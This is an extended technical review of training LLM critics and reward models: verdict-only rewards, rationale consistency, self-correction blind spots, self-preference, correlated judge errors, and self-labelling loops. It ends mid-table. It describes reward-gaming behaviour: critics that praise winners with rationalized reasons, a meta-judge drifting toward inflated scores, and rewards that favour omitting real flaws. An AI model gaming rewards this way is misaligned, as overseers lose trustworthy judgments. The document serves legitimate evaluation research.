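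The label leaks into the reward head's training data, as it does when humans write critiques to justify an existing ranking, so the head learns to treat critiques as always right.

The critic has a subtler problem. It has to learn, without the label, to write text that depended on the label. The best it can do is reproduce a mixture:

P(A won) × critiques that argue for A + P(B won) × critiques that argue for B

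Suppose the critic's best estimate, from the prompt and answers alone, is that A has a 70% chance of having won. Then 70% of its critiques will argue for A and 30% for B. All of them will sound confident, because every critique it learned from was written with the outcome known. A critique will side with the winner only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but a head trained on the rationalized critiques would treat the critique's verdict as certain.

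The developer can protect the head by training only the critic on rationalized critiques, then training the head on new critiques that the critic writes without seeing the label. The head can then learn the true odds, but the critic's critiques will still sound confident about judgments that are partly guesses.

### Reinforcement learning on verdicts

In reinforcement learning, the critic writes critiques, receives rewards for them, and writes the next batch with updated parameters. Because it always trains on its own text, it learns to continue from its own earlier sentences, including those with mistakes, which avoids exposure bias. However, the reward comes at the end of the critique and doesn't identify which sentence went wrong.

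The studies below use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The critic writes several critiques of the same pair, usually eight, and the weight of each depends on how its reward compares with the others:

w(c) = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and six of the eight verdicts are right. Each critique with a right verdict gets a weight of 0.58, and each of the other two gets −1.73. A critique that found the sign error gets the same 0.58 as one that preferred the winner for its layout.

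If all eight verdicts are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the critic learns nothing from the pair. This happens most often on the pairs that the critic most consistently gets wrong. When the critic has a 1% chance of reaching the right verdict, 92% of groups contain no right verdict. The label holds outside information about such pairs, but training can use it only to select among critiques that the critic already writes.

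Even when some verdicts are right, training may mostly reward bad critiques. Suppose that 2% of critiques find the flaw in an answer, and another 18% reject the answer for some other reason. Nine tenths of the rewarded critiques then miss the flaw. If the other reason is easy to apply to other answers, as a preference for longer answers would be, training will probably strengthen the critic's reliance on it much faster than its ability to find the flaw.

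### How often right verdicts have flawed critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured this on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators explain their preferences. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model's critiques with the human ones, and a critique counted as flawed if it did not match well enough. The last column of the table gives the share of right verdicts that came with flawed critiques. The column before it gives the share expected from the guessing example, (1 − a) / a, where a is the model's accuracy on HelpSteer3.

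| Model | Right verdicts | Flawed, if the rest guess | Flawed, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 24% | 34% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65% | 54% | 44% |

The guessing model is crude, but its predictions are roughly right. For the two larger models, the measured share is higher than predicted. Their flawed critiques may have relied on shortcuts that work better than chance, or the comparison may have rejected good reasons that the annotator didn't mention. Gemini also graded its own critiques along with its competitors', which could have made its results look better.

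The researchers checked the grading on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. When Gemini compared each critique with the core points of a human critique, its grades matched 92% of the labels. Without the human critique, agreement fell to 73%. For the smaller GPT-5 mini, it fell from 86% to 49%. The sample is small, but the differences are large. A model is much better at checking a critique when it is given the human's objections than when it has only the answers.

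### What happens to the reasons during training

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how the critic's reasons change when training rewards only the verdict. They took 1,000 examples from HelpSteer3 and used GPT-5 to break the annotators' explanations into separate reasons, 4.4 per example on average. The model under test lists its own reasons, limited to five, before giving a verdict. A second model then matches these with the human reasons and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can take part in only one match, so a single vague statement can't cover several human points. The result is called rationale consistency:

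rationale consistency = average of (total match score / number of human reasons)

One example asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips, including the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress. Annotators preferred answer B because A never names the game, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, though they noted that B leaves out playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3's reasons matched three of the annotators' four points, while o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini also praised B's heading, which states that the advertisements are under 100 characters, apparently without counting the characters.

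The best of the 19 models had a consistency of only about 0.4. The score for o3-mini was almost 50% lower than for o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. Scores were nearly the same whether Qwen or DeepSeek-R1 was the matching model.

Wang and colleagues say models like o3-mini show "deceptive alignment", meaning that they reach the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually means that a model with different goals behaves well in training to keep those goals, and nothing in these experiments suggests that.

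They then trained critics with GRPO in two ways. One reward depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied the verdict reward by the average precision of the critic's reasons, which is higher when the reasons that match the annotator's come early in the list. A correct verdict with no matching reasons gets no reward. Suppose an annotator gave four reasons and the critic lists three, of which the first and third match. Precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42.

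Wang and colleagues measured consistency on HelpSteer3, which also supplied the training data, and on creative-writing examples from a different group of annotators:

| Reward in training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdict only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Verdict and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the critic's reasons less like human ones on both HelpSteer3 and creative writing. Rewarding the reasons improved them considerably on HelpSteer3 but only slightly on creative writing. The critic seems to have learned a lot about what HelpSteer3's annotators value, and less about how to give good reasons in general.

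Training also changed the kind of reasons the model gave. Before training, 17.76% of the listed reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. Verdict-only training raised this share to 61.97% and made comments on style alone much more common. Training with rewarded reasons reduced the share to 0.05%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model often picks a winner first and then praises it, which they think happens because checking evidence takes work and has little effect on the reward.

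Part of the fall in consistency on HelpSteer3 may come from how consistency is measured. The instructions for breaking up the human explanations say to keep only points about problems or errors. A critic that switches from criticising the loser to praising the winner will match fewer of these points, even if its praise is accurate. This can't be the whole explanation, because the creative-writing reasons include praise, and consistency fell further there.

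The RM-NLHF experiments showed another sign of the same decline. On HelpSteer3, the critic trained on verdicts alone used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, while the one also rewarded for its critiques used 4,436. The verdict-only critic used words like "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" more often, and "incorrect" and "unrelated" less often.

### Whether right verdicts are enough

A developer who only needs a reward model to choose between answers could reply that the reasons don't matter as long as the verdicts improve. Verdicts did improve in the RM-NLHF experiments, where verdict-only training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 0.521 to 0.616. Wang and colleagues give no accuracy for their models before training, so their results can only show which reward works better.

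Rewarding the critic's reasons also improved its verdicts on new tasks, even though the two critics earned almost the same verdict reward during training. On JudgeBench, which has difficult questions on knowledge and reasoning, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 79.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for the 30-billion-parameter one. On RM-Bench, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points. A critic can learn a shortcut that works as well as careful checking on familiar pairs but fails on unfamiliar ones, and verdict accuracy on the training data won't reveal the problem.

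Results are more mixed when a reward model trains another model. Wang and colleagues used both versions of the larger critic for this and tested the resulting models on Arena Hard v2:

| Reward model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 41.1% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 19.1% | 62.0% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 21.2% | 69.1% |

The verdict-only reward model provided about three quarters of the gain in each column. The confidence intervals of the two trained versions overlap on hard prompts, so the difference there may be noise, but they are clearly separate on creative writing. Creative writing prompts often contain requirements that are easy to check and easy to overlook, such as a word limit, and Wang and colleagues think a verdict-only reward is easier to exploit on these prompts.

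In a similar test with the RM-NLHF critics, four judge models compared the answers of two trained models. In 52% of comparisons they preferred the model whose reward model had learned from human critiques, and in 39% they preferred the other. The preferred model's answers were shorter, so a bias towards longer answers doesn't explain the result.

The clearest warning comes from programming, where the verdict-only critic did slightly worse than chance. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 77.1% of the problems in HumanEval+, a coding test, with a single attempt, so picking at random from several attempts would also have scored about 77.1%. When the critic picked, the score was 76.3% with two attempts, 75.8% with four and 75.0% with eight, as more attempts gave it more chances to pick a bad one. The drop amounts to only three or four of the 164 problems, but with eight attempts the critic that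 had also learned from human critiques reached 86.0%, which is 18 more problems than the verdict-only critic. In mathematics the verdict-only critic did help, raising the score from 62.9% to 66.0% with eight attempts, compared with 67.6% for the other critic.

Bad reasons do more direct harm when someone acts on them. In another RM-NLHF test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the same answers using only the comments from one of two critics. After the rewrite, 82.3% of the programs were correct with comments from the verdict-only critic, and 87.2% were correct with comments from the critic that had learned from human critiques.

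Verdict-only training does improve accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, but it is much weaker for selecting among many answers or giving feedback.

Rewarding a critic for its reasons can also fail. In early RM-NLHF experiments, the reward depended on how many of the human's points the critic covered, and the critic learned to write far too many points. A later version repeated the same point over and over. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the critic gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

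These rewards, and MetaRM's predictions of them, also depend on what the annotators noticed. Suppose an annotator gave four reasons, and a critic lists a single reason that matches one of them. Average precision gives this critique 0.25. If the critic first mentions a real flaw that the annotator missed, the matching reason falls to second place and the score halves to 0.125, so the critic would get a higher reward by leaving that flaw out.

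## Whether evaluators miss errors they share

When an annotator misses a flaw, a critic or a second annotator may catch it. But if the critic, the source of the labels and the judge of the finished reward model all miss the same flaw, neither training nor testing will reveal it. How often this happens depends on how systematic models' mistakes are and how many of those mistakes different models share.

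### Errors in a model's own text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models leave mistakes uncorrected because they can't recognise them or for some other reason. It puts the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model has to continue a reply that already begins with the false answer. If a model corrects the user but not itself, it can recognise the mistake and must be leaving it uncorrected for some other reason.

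Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with an error inserted into the solution, and 448 solutions in which a language model had made a genuine error. The measure compares how often the model still reaches the right answer:

blind-spot rate = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On average, 14 open models recovered from errors in their own replies 64.5% less often than from the same errors in the user's message. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message recovers from only 28% of them in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3% on average without any training, so the models could correct many of these errors but usually didn't.

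Tsui attributes this mainly to training data. The typical example in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset contains no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced its blind-spot rate by 76.0%, and models built for reasoning had little or no blind spot. Reference critiques probably resemble the ordinary datasets, so a critic that imitates them gets little practice at retracting a mistake.

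Tsui also found a consistent difference between a model's internal states in the two versions. Shifting the state towards the user's version made two models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" hardly moved the state in that direction, so it seems to work differently.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026), a theoretical follow-up, treats an error as a disturbance that passes from one token to the next. It claims that the blind spot occurs exactly when a number ρ, which measures whether the disturbance grows or fades, is at least 1, and that a word like "Wait" works only if its effect exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But the proof derives the opposite condition, that the effect must be below this threshold. The threshold is also zero or negative whenever ρ is at least 1, so under the claimed condition any word would cure the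 blind spot. The theory also treats a model's own error as a different kind of input from a user's error, although Tsui inserted both as the same text. Tsui's training experiments are much better evidence about causes.

The answer a reward model reviews normally comes from another model and is part of the prompt. It is therefore like a user's message, where models are better at correcting errors, unless the prompt format puts it in the critic's own turn. Tsui's result applies mainly to false statements in the critique itself, such as the CLoud critic's claim that −1 solves the puzzle. Once the critic has written that, it is unlikely to take it back. Similarly, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step of a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and found that it corrected the error in 27% of cases.

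Adding "Wait" to every critique might help, but every item in Tsui's benchmark contains an error, so the benchmark can't show how often the word would make a critic withdraw a correct statement. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites work in which self-correction turned correct answers into wrong ones. The paper proposes reviewing a text in a fresh session so that the model treats it as someone else's, but it doesn't measure the blind spot.

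Neither remedy gives a model knowledge it lacks. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as outside text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors the models could have caught, but about nine in ten went uncorrected even when they seemed to be someone else's. These uncorrected errors are closer to the blind spots that matter when training a critic on its own critiques.

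### Separating self-preference from quality

If models overlook their own kind of error, they might also rate their own answers too highly. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that they do, and that the bias rises in line with a model's ability to recognise its own text. But a good model often prefers its own answer because that answer is better.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, knowledge and programming questions whose answers can be checked. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, and most of their preference for their own answers was justified. However, strong models still tended to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer to another model's right one in 86% of cases.

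This still doesn't prove favouritism. The problems that a strong model gets wrong are ones it finds hard, so it may misjudge anyone's answers to them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the difference between the two votes counts as self-preference:

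| Judge | Task | Votes for its own wrong answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. A real bias remained for some larger models, although the first row is based on only 20 problems. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects and an increase for Qwen models.

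Open-ended answers have no answer key, so the analysis needs some other measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings of 5,364 answers by nine models. In simplified form, their regression is

judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ × (1 if the answer is the judge's own) + error

with a further term for answers from the judge's model family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a positive γ, and Llama 3 8B a negative one.

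Noise in the human scores can produce a positive γ even when the judge is unbiased. Suppose a judge's scores equal true quality exactly, its own answers are one point better than the rest, and half the variation in human scores within each group is noise. The regression then estimates β as 0.5, so it attributes half of the one-point gap to quality and half to self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues averaged three human ratings per answer, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

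*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on a task that removed writing style from the comparison. Each model picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and all ten then rated the selections. Self-preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for quality and each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Labels still affected the ratings. Regardless of which model had made them, selections scored about 4.9 on a seven-point scale when the prompt called them the judge's own and 4.5 when it attributed them to another language model. The study doesn't rule out self-preference for ordinary answers, because style may be the main reason models favour their own writing. But the label effect suggests that developers shouldn't tell a critic who wrote the answer.

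Self-preference is probably a secondary problem for most reward models. *EngTrace* (2025) found that judges can be free of it and still perform poorly on engineering problems. Excluding judges from the same family as the model under test hardly changed the scores, but each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps in most of the material.

### How many errors different models share

A second model can catch the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks. One model solved problems and another accepted or rejected the solutions. Its measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right.

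Suppose 60% of solutions are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 60% of the wrong ones, 69% of accepted solutions are right, a gain of 9 points. If it accepts only 30% of the wrong ones, the gain is 22 points.

The gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked those of another family, and it shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. This may be partly because reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer easy errors for a second check to catch. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96% of their outputs.

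Models from different families can still make the same errors, though. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

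Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern among judges of preference pairs. They convert the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

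Some of this correlation may come from errors in the reference labels. If 3% of the labels are wrong, judges that answer those pairs correctly will all be marked wrong. Two judges that each err independently on 5% of pairs would then show a correlation of 0.33 and an accuracy of about 92%. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among their small open judges, but those judges make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect on the correlation. Label errors may also explain some of the correlation in Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice results.

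Even with an error correlation of 0.56, a second judge has some use. If both judges were 92% accurate, the second would be right on about 40% of the pairs the first gets wrong. They would disagree on 6.5% of pairs, and the first judge would be wrong in half of those. Frontier and small open judges had an error correlation of only 0.07. A small judge with 66% accuracy would therefore dispute 55% of the frontier judge's errors, but it would disagree on 35% of all pairs, so a human would have to check far more pairs that the frontier judge got right.

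A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues simulated a failure confined to one group of judges by reversing the labels on pairs where that group strongly backed the rejected answer. The judges' majority decisions became less reliable, even though the correlation between their votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, as if they had become more independent.

Not every study finds shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two quite different kinds of judge made errors in the same places, but *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) found the errors that different models caught in scientific papers "surprisingly uncorrelated". The different tasks may explain this. A reviewer of a long paper can name only some of its problems, and its selection may be partly random, whereas judges choosing between two answers can all be misled by the same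 feature. If so, adding a second model may improve a critique's list of flaws more than its verdict.

### When one model sets the standard and checks the result

Shared errors are hardest to notice when the model that taught the reward model also evaluates it. In Ankner and colleagues' CLoud experiments, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct chose the preferred answers, wrote the reference critiques, and judged the best-of-N results.

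To take an invented case, suppose this model picks the wrong answer in 10% of pairs because it misses a certain flaw. One reward model copies all its choices. Another recognises the flaw, and is right on 95% of the other pairs:

| | Agreement with the large model | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the large model | 100% | 90% |
| Recognises the flaw | 85.5% | 95.5% |

A developer who relied on the large model's verdicts would choose the worse reward model, and further training to match those verdicts would remove the better reward model's advantage.

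Kim and colleagues showed this effect in real models by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it counted shared wrong answers as right. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed.

CLoud and the conventional reward models learned from the same labels, so errors in the labels alone don't explain why CLoud did better. But only the CLoud models imitated the large model's critiques, which could have given them an advantage when the same model judged the best-of-N results. RewardBench doesn't use that model's labels, and CLoud's gains were larger there, so its advantage is unlikely to be entirely artificial. Neither result shows whether CLoud inherited the large model's blind spots, because an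 average over many kinds of prompt can hide them.

Studies of bias can have the same weakness. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference using pairs of answers from 20 models, with two other language models deciding which pairs were equally good. It found that more capable models were often no less biased. But if both of the deciding models miss a flaw in one answer, a judge that correctly prefers its own sounder answer will look biased. Human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

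Adding more model judges doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves matched how model judges rated their behaviour, but not how humans rated it. Agreement among the judges would have made those descriptions look accurate.

### Tests for blind spots

The most direct test is to add one flaw to each of a set of sound answers and measure how often the critic flags each class of flaw, such as sign errors, invented sources or ignored length limits. People should choose the classes, because a model from the critic's own family may leave out the same flaws that the critic misses.

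The test must include the unaltered answers. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), a judge of clinical notes found the planted defect in all 126 altered notes, but it also flagged 28 of 40 clean ones. *EngTrace* planted 60 digit errors and 60 conceptual errors, and counted an error as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step and not the original. With 60 cases per class, a catch rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is precise enough to identify a class of errors that a critic often misses but not to compare two similar critics.

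Someone also has to check that the planted flaws are real errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a manual audit confirmed 33 of 40. Planted flaws may also be too obvious. The first errors planted for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* were so basic that models found them all, and making harder ones required deleting information from the papers as well as inserting mistakes.

Even good planted flaws tend to be easier to catch than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that withholds doubtful database answers. Its model-based checks led it to withhold 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, but it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced itself. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap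 in training. Models were taught to correct inserted errors, but the skill carried over poorly to their own. A low catch rate on planted flaws is therefore strong evidence of a blind spot, but a high one does little to rule one out.

Evaluations should also report accuracy for each class of natural error. If a reward model ranks 30% of pairs correctly in a class that makes up 3% of the test, and 90% of all other pairs, its overall accuracy is still 88.2%. Its accuracy in that class is worse than guessing, and a policy trained on its scores could learn to produce that kind of error.

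To find classes that nobody thought of, humans can label the pairs on which the critic disagrees with a second model. This finds errors with few labels, but it misses every error that both models make. To find those, humans can also label a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree. In the earlier example of two judges with 92% accuracy, about 5% of their agreements would be shared errors, so a sample of 100 should contain around five. The humans should label these pairs without seeing the models' verdicts. They can also write down their reasons, to be used as a standard for the critiques. Li and colleagues turned human feedback into a checklist of this kind and penalised critiques both for missing points and for adding others.

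After a test finds a wrong ranking, the developer can change the critique and score the same answers again. If a human critique that describes the flaw, without revealing which answer won, corrects the ranking, the head can use the information and the critic failed to supply it. If the ranking stays wrong, the head gives the critique too little weight or none. Removing the critique shows whether it caused the error, but a head that has always had a critique may behave oddly without one. Replacing it with a critique of an unrelated answer keeps the input closer to its usual form.

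A final variation applies Tsui's method to the critic. The developer inserts a false approval, such as "The calculation is correct", into the critic's unfinished critique and lets the critic continue. The developer then puts the same sentence in the prompt as another reader's comment. If the critic rejects the comment but builds on the approval in its own critique, it can recognise the error, and training it to retract statements may help. If it accepts the sentence in both places, it probably needs outside information.

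## When the model also supplies the preference labels

All the training methods described so far take their preference labels from human annotators, an answer key or a larger model. Some methods use the reward model's own judgments instead. The model critiques two answers and picks the better one, and the developer stores that choice as the preference label for the next round of training. If the model consistently misjudges a pair, nothing in this loop can correct the error.

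When the label is the majority verdict from several of the model's own critiques, the earlier formula for filtered critiques becomes

average update = ∇ P(verdict agrees with the model's own majority)

Training then makes the model more consistent, but more accurate only where the majority was already right.

### A vote among nine judgments

Suppose that on 80% of pairs, a single judgment by a reward model is right 70% of the time. The other 20% involve a flaw the model tends to overlook, and a single judgment of those pairs is right only 40% of the time. The developer samples nine judgments of each pair, takes the majority as the label, and trains the model until its single judgments are right as often as those labels. The trained model then labels the pairs again.

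| Rounds of training | First group right | Second group right | All pairs right | Two judgments of a pair agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 40% | 64% | 57% |
| 1 | 90% | 27% | 77% | 78% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 6% | 81% | 98% |
| 3 | 100% | under 0.1% | 80% | 100% |

Average accuracy rises by 17 points in two rounds, while accuracy on the second group falls from 40% to 6%. After the third round the average settles at 80%, which is the share of pairs that the untrained model labeled correctly more than half the time. The untrained model could reach the same 80% with a majority vote over enough of its own answers on each pair. A developer without outside labels would see only the last column, which looks like steady progress.

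Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives the same turning point at 50% for reinforcement learning. The model gives three answers to a problem, and each answer that matches the majority earns a reward. If answers are right with probability p, a right answer earns the reward when at least one of the other two is also right, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². A wrong answer earns it with probability 1 − p². The difference is 2p − 1, and the average push on the log-odds of a right answer is

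F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is 0.084 for the first group and −0.048 for the second. It fades towards 0% and 100%, where the answers hardly vary.

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in image classifiers. They call it "confirmation bias" when a network overfits to its own wrong labels. They reduced it by blending training images and their labels, and by keeping some human-labelled images in every batch.

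The example assumes that the nine judgments of a pair are independent and equally likely to be right. If the developer samples them at a low temperature and gets near-copies, the vote amplifies less. The example also assumes that every pair in a group has the same chance of being judged correctly. If half the pairs in the second group started at 10% and half at 70%, the average would still be 40%, but voting would raise it to 45% in the first round and 50% in the second. An accuracy below 50% on a class of flaws therefore doesn't prove that self-labelling will make that class worse.

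The most doubtful assumption is that training on one group does not affect the other. If training on the first group lifted the second from 40% to above 50% before the first vote, voting would raise both groups. Whether such transfer happens is an empirical question, and the methods below differ in how much outside information they use.

### Self-rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B both to answer prompts and to judge answers. They started with 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A fine-tuned model wrote the justifications and scores in the judging examples, and Yuan and colleagues kept the examples whose ranking agreed with a human ranking.

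After that, the model labelled its own data. In each round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts. The model being trained wrote four answers to each and scored them out of 5, averaging three judgments per answer. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless they tied. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the model on 3,964 of these pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second.

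The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Yuan and colleagues found that the model also got better at judging answers. Its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, which they took to mean that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

An outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, was still used to decide when each round of training should stop, by comparing successive checkpoints on 253 validation prompts. This matters because results can improve at first and get worse later.

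This method trains the model on which answers are better, so the model's judging improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) added training for the judging itself. The model also acts as a "meta-judge" that compares two of its own judgments of an answer and picks the better one. DPO then trains the model on these choices too. The length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%.

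However, the meta-judge increasingly preferred whichever judgment gave the higher score. Training on these choices teaches the judge to give high scores regardless of the answer's quality. As more answers get full marks, the scores distinguish good answers from bad ones less often.

DICE, from *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), ranks answers without written judgments. After a first stage of DPO on outside preferences, it scores each new answer by how much more probable that stage made it, then trains the model on the resulting ranking. Performance fell in the third iteration. Accumulating label errors could explain the fall, but so could optimising too hard against a slightly wrong score.

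### GRAM-R²: labels from the model, reasons from a specialist

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, started with much more outside information: about a million labelled pairs from public datasets, and 40,500 pairs from HelpSteer3 with human-written reasons. Their procedure was:

1. Train Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3 to explain why a given answer won. This is the preference-proving model.
2. Have it write reasons for the million labelled pairs, and train the reward model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the labels and reasons.
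3. Have the reward model judge 750,000 unlabelled pairs several times each, take the majority as the label, and keep the 500,000 most confident and well-formed examples.
4. Have the preference-proving model write reasons for these labels, and retrain the reward model on everything so far.

They ran the last two steps three times on new data, then fine-tuned the reward model on the human reasons in HelpSteer3.

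The resulting model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench and 81.0% on JudgeBench. A reward model that was trained on the same million labels but wrote no reasons scored 79.2% and 76.9%.

Most of this gain seems to come from the reasons. A variant trained on the self-labelled pairs without any reasons scored 80.4% on RM-Bench, only 1.2 points above the model without self-labelled data. When the reward model wrote its own reasons for the unlabelled pairs, the score was 84.1%. The human explanations used to train the preference-proving model also made a large difference. In a smaller test with 100,000 labelled pairs, reasons from the trained Qwen3-14B led to a score of 74.3% on RM-Bench, compared with 64.7% for reasons from GPT-4o, which was only prompted.

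A variant trained without the million labelled pairs still reached 82.6%. This could mean that self-labelling works well on its own, unless the model that supplied labels for the 1.5 million unlabelled pairs had itself learned from the million labelled ones. In that case, its labels would have passed on information from those pairs.

Filtering by confidence is a sensible precaution, and Wang and colleagues found that keeping 700,000 pairs per round gave worse results than keeping 500,000. But filtering can make labels less accurate where the model has a blind spot. In the example with nine judgments, keeping only the pairs on which at least seven agree discards 57% of the pairs and raises the overall accuracy of the labels from 77% to 88%. In the second group, however, accuracy falls from 27% to 10%, because a strong majority there is usually wrong.

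The preference-proving model doesn't catch these errors, since its task is to defend whatever label it receives. For each label it writes four candidate explanations, and the developer keeps the one with the highest value of

score = −log P(explanation | pair and label) / log P(explanation)

Suppose two explanations both have a log-probability of −60 given the pair and label. Without that context, the first has −120 and the second −75. Their scores are −0.5 and −0.8, so the first wins because it is more specific to the pair. This scoring removes stock phrases, but a false claim about one particular answer is also specific, so a wrong label can enter the training data with a detailed argument in its favour.

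Taking the majority of 16 judgments from the finished model raised its accuracy by only 0.4 points on RM-Bench and 0.6 on JudgeBench. Most of its remaining errors are therefore consistent across samples, so majority voting would not correct them in another round of self-labelling either.

### ConsistRM: a memory of past labels

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, trained Qwen3 models to compare pairs from HelpSteer3 with labels from the models' own verdicts. They count a verdict for one answer as +1 and for the other as −1. The label is

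label = sign(average of eight current verdicts + average of past labels for this pair)

If the sum is zero, the pair receives no reward in that round. Otherwise, critiques that agree with the label receive +1 and the others receive −1. Among those that agree, the critiques most similar in meaning to the rest receive an extra 0.1.

The memory makes a label very hard to reverse. If all past labels for a pair are +1, the sum can't be negative, and even eight verdicts of −1 only bring it to zero. Storing that zero lowers the average of past labels, so a strong vote can reverse the label in the next round. The memory protects a correct early label if the model later drifts, but it preserves a wrong one just as strongly. Each pair comes up only four times in training, which leaves little time to undo a mistake.

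For Qwen3-8B, the average scores on five benchmarks were:

| Source of the labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 70.9 |
| Human labels | 72.5 |
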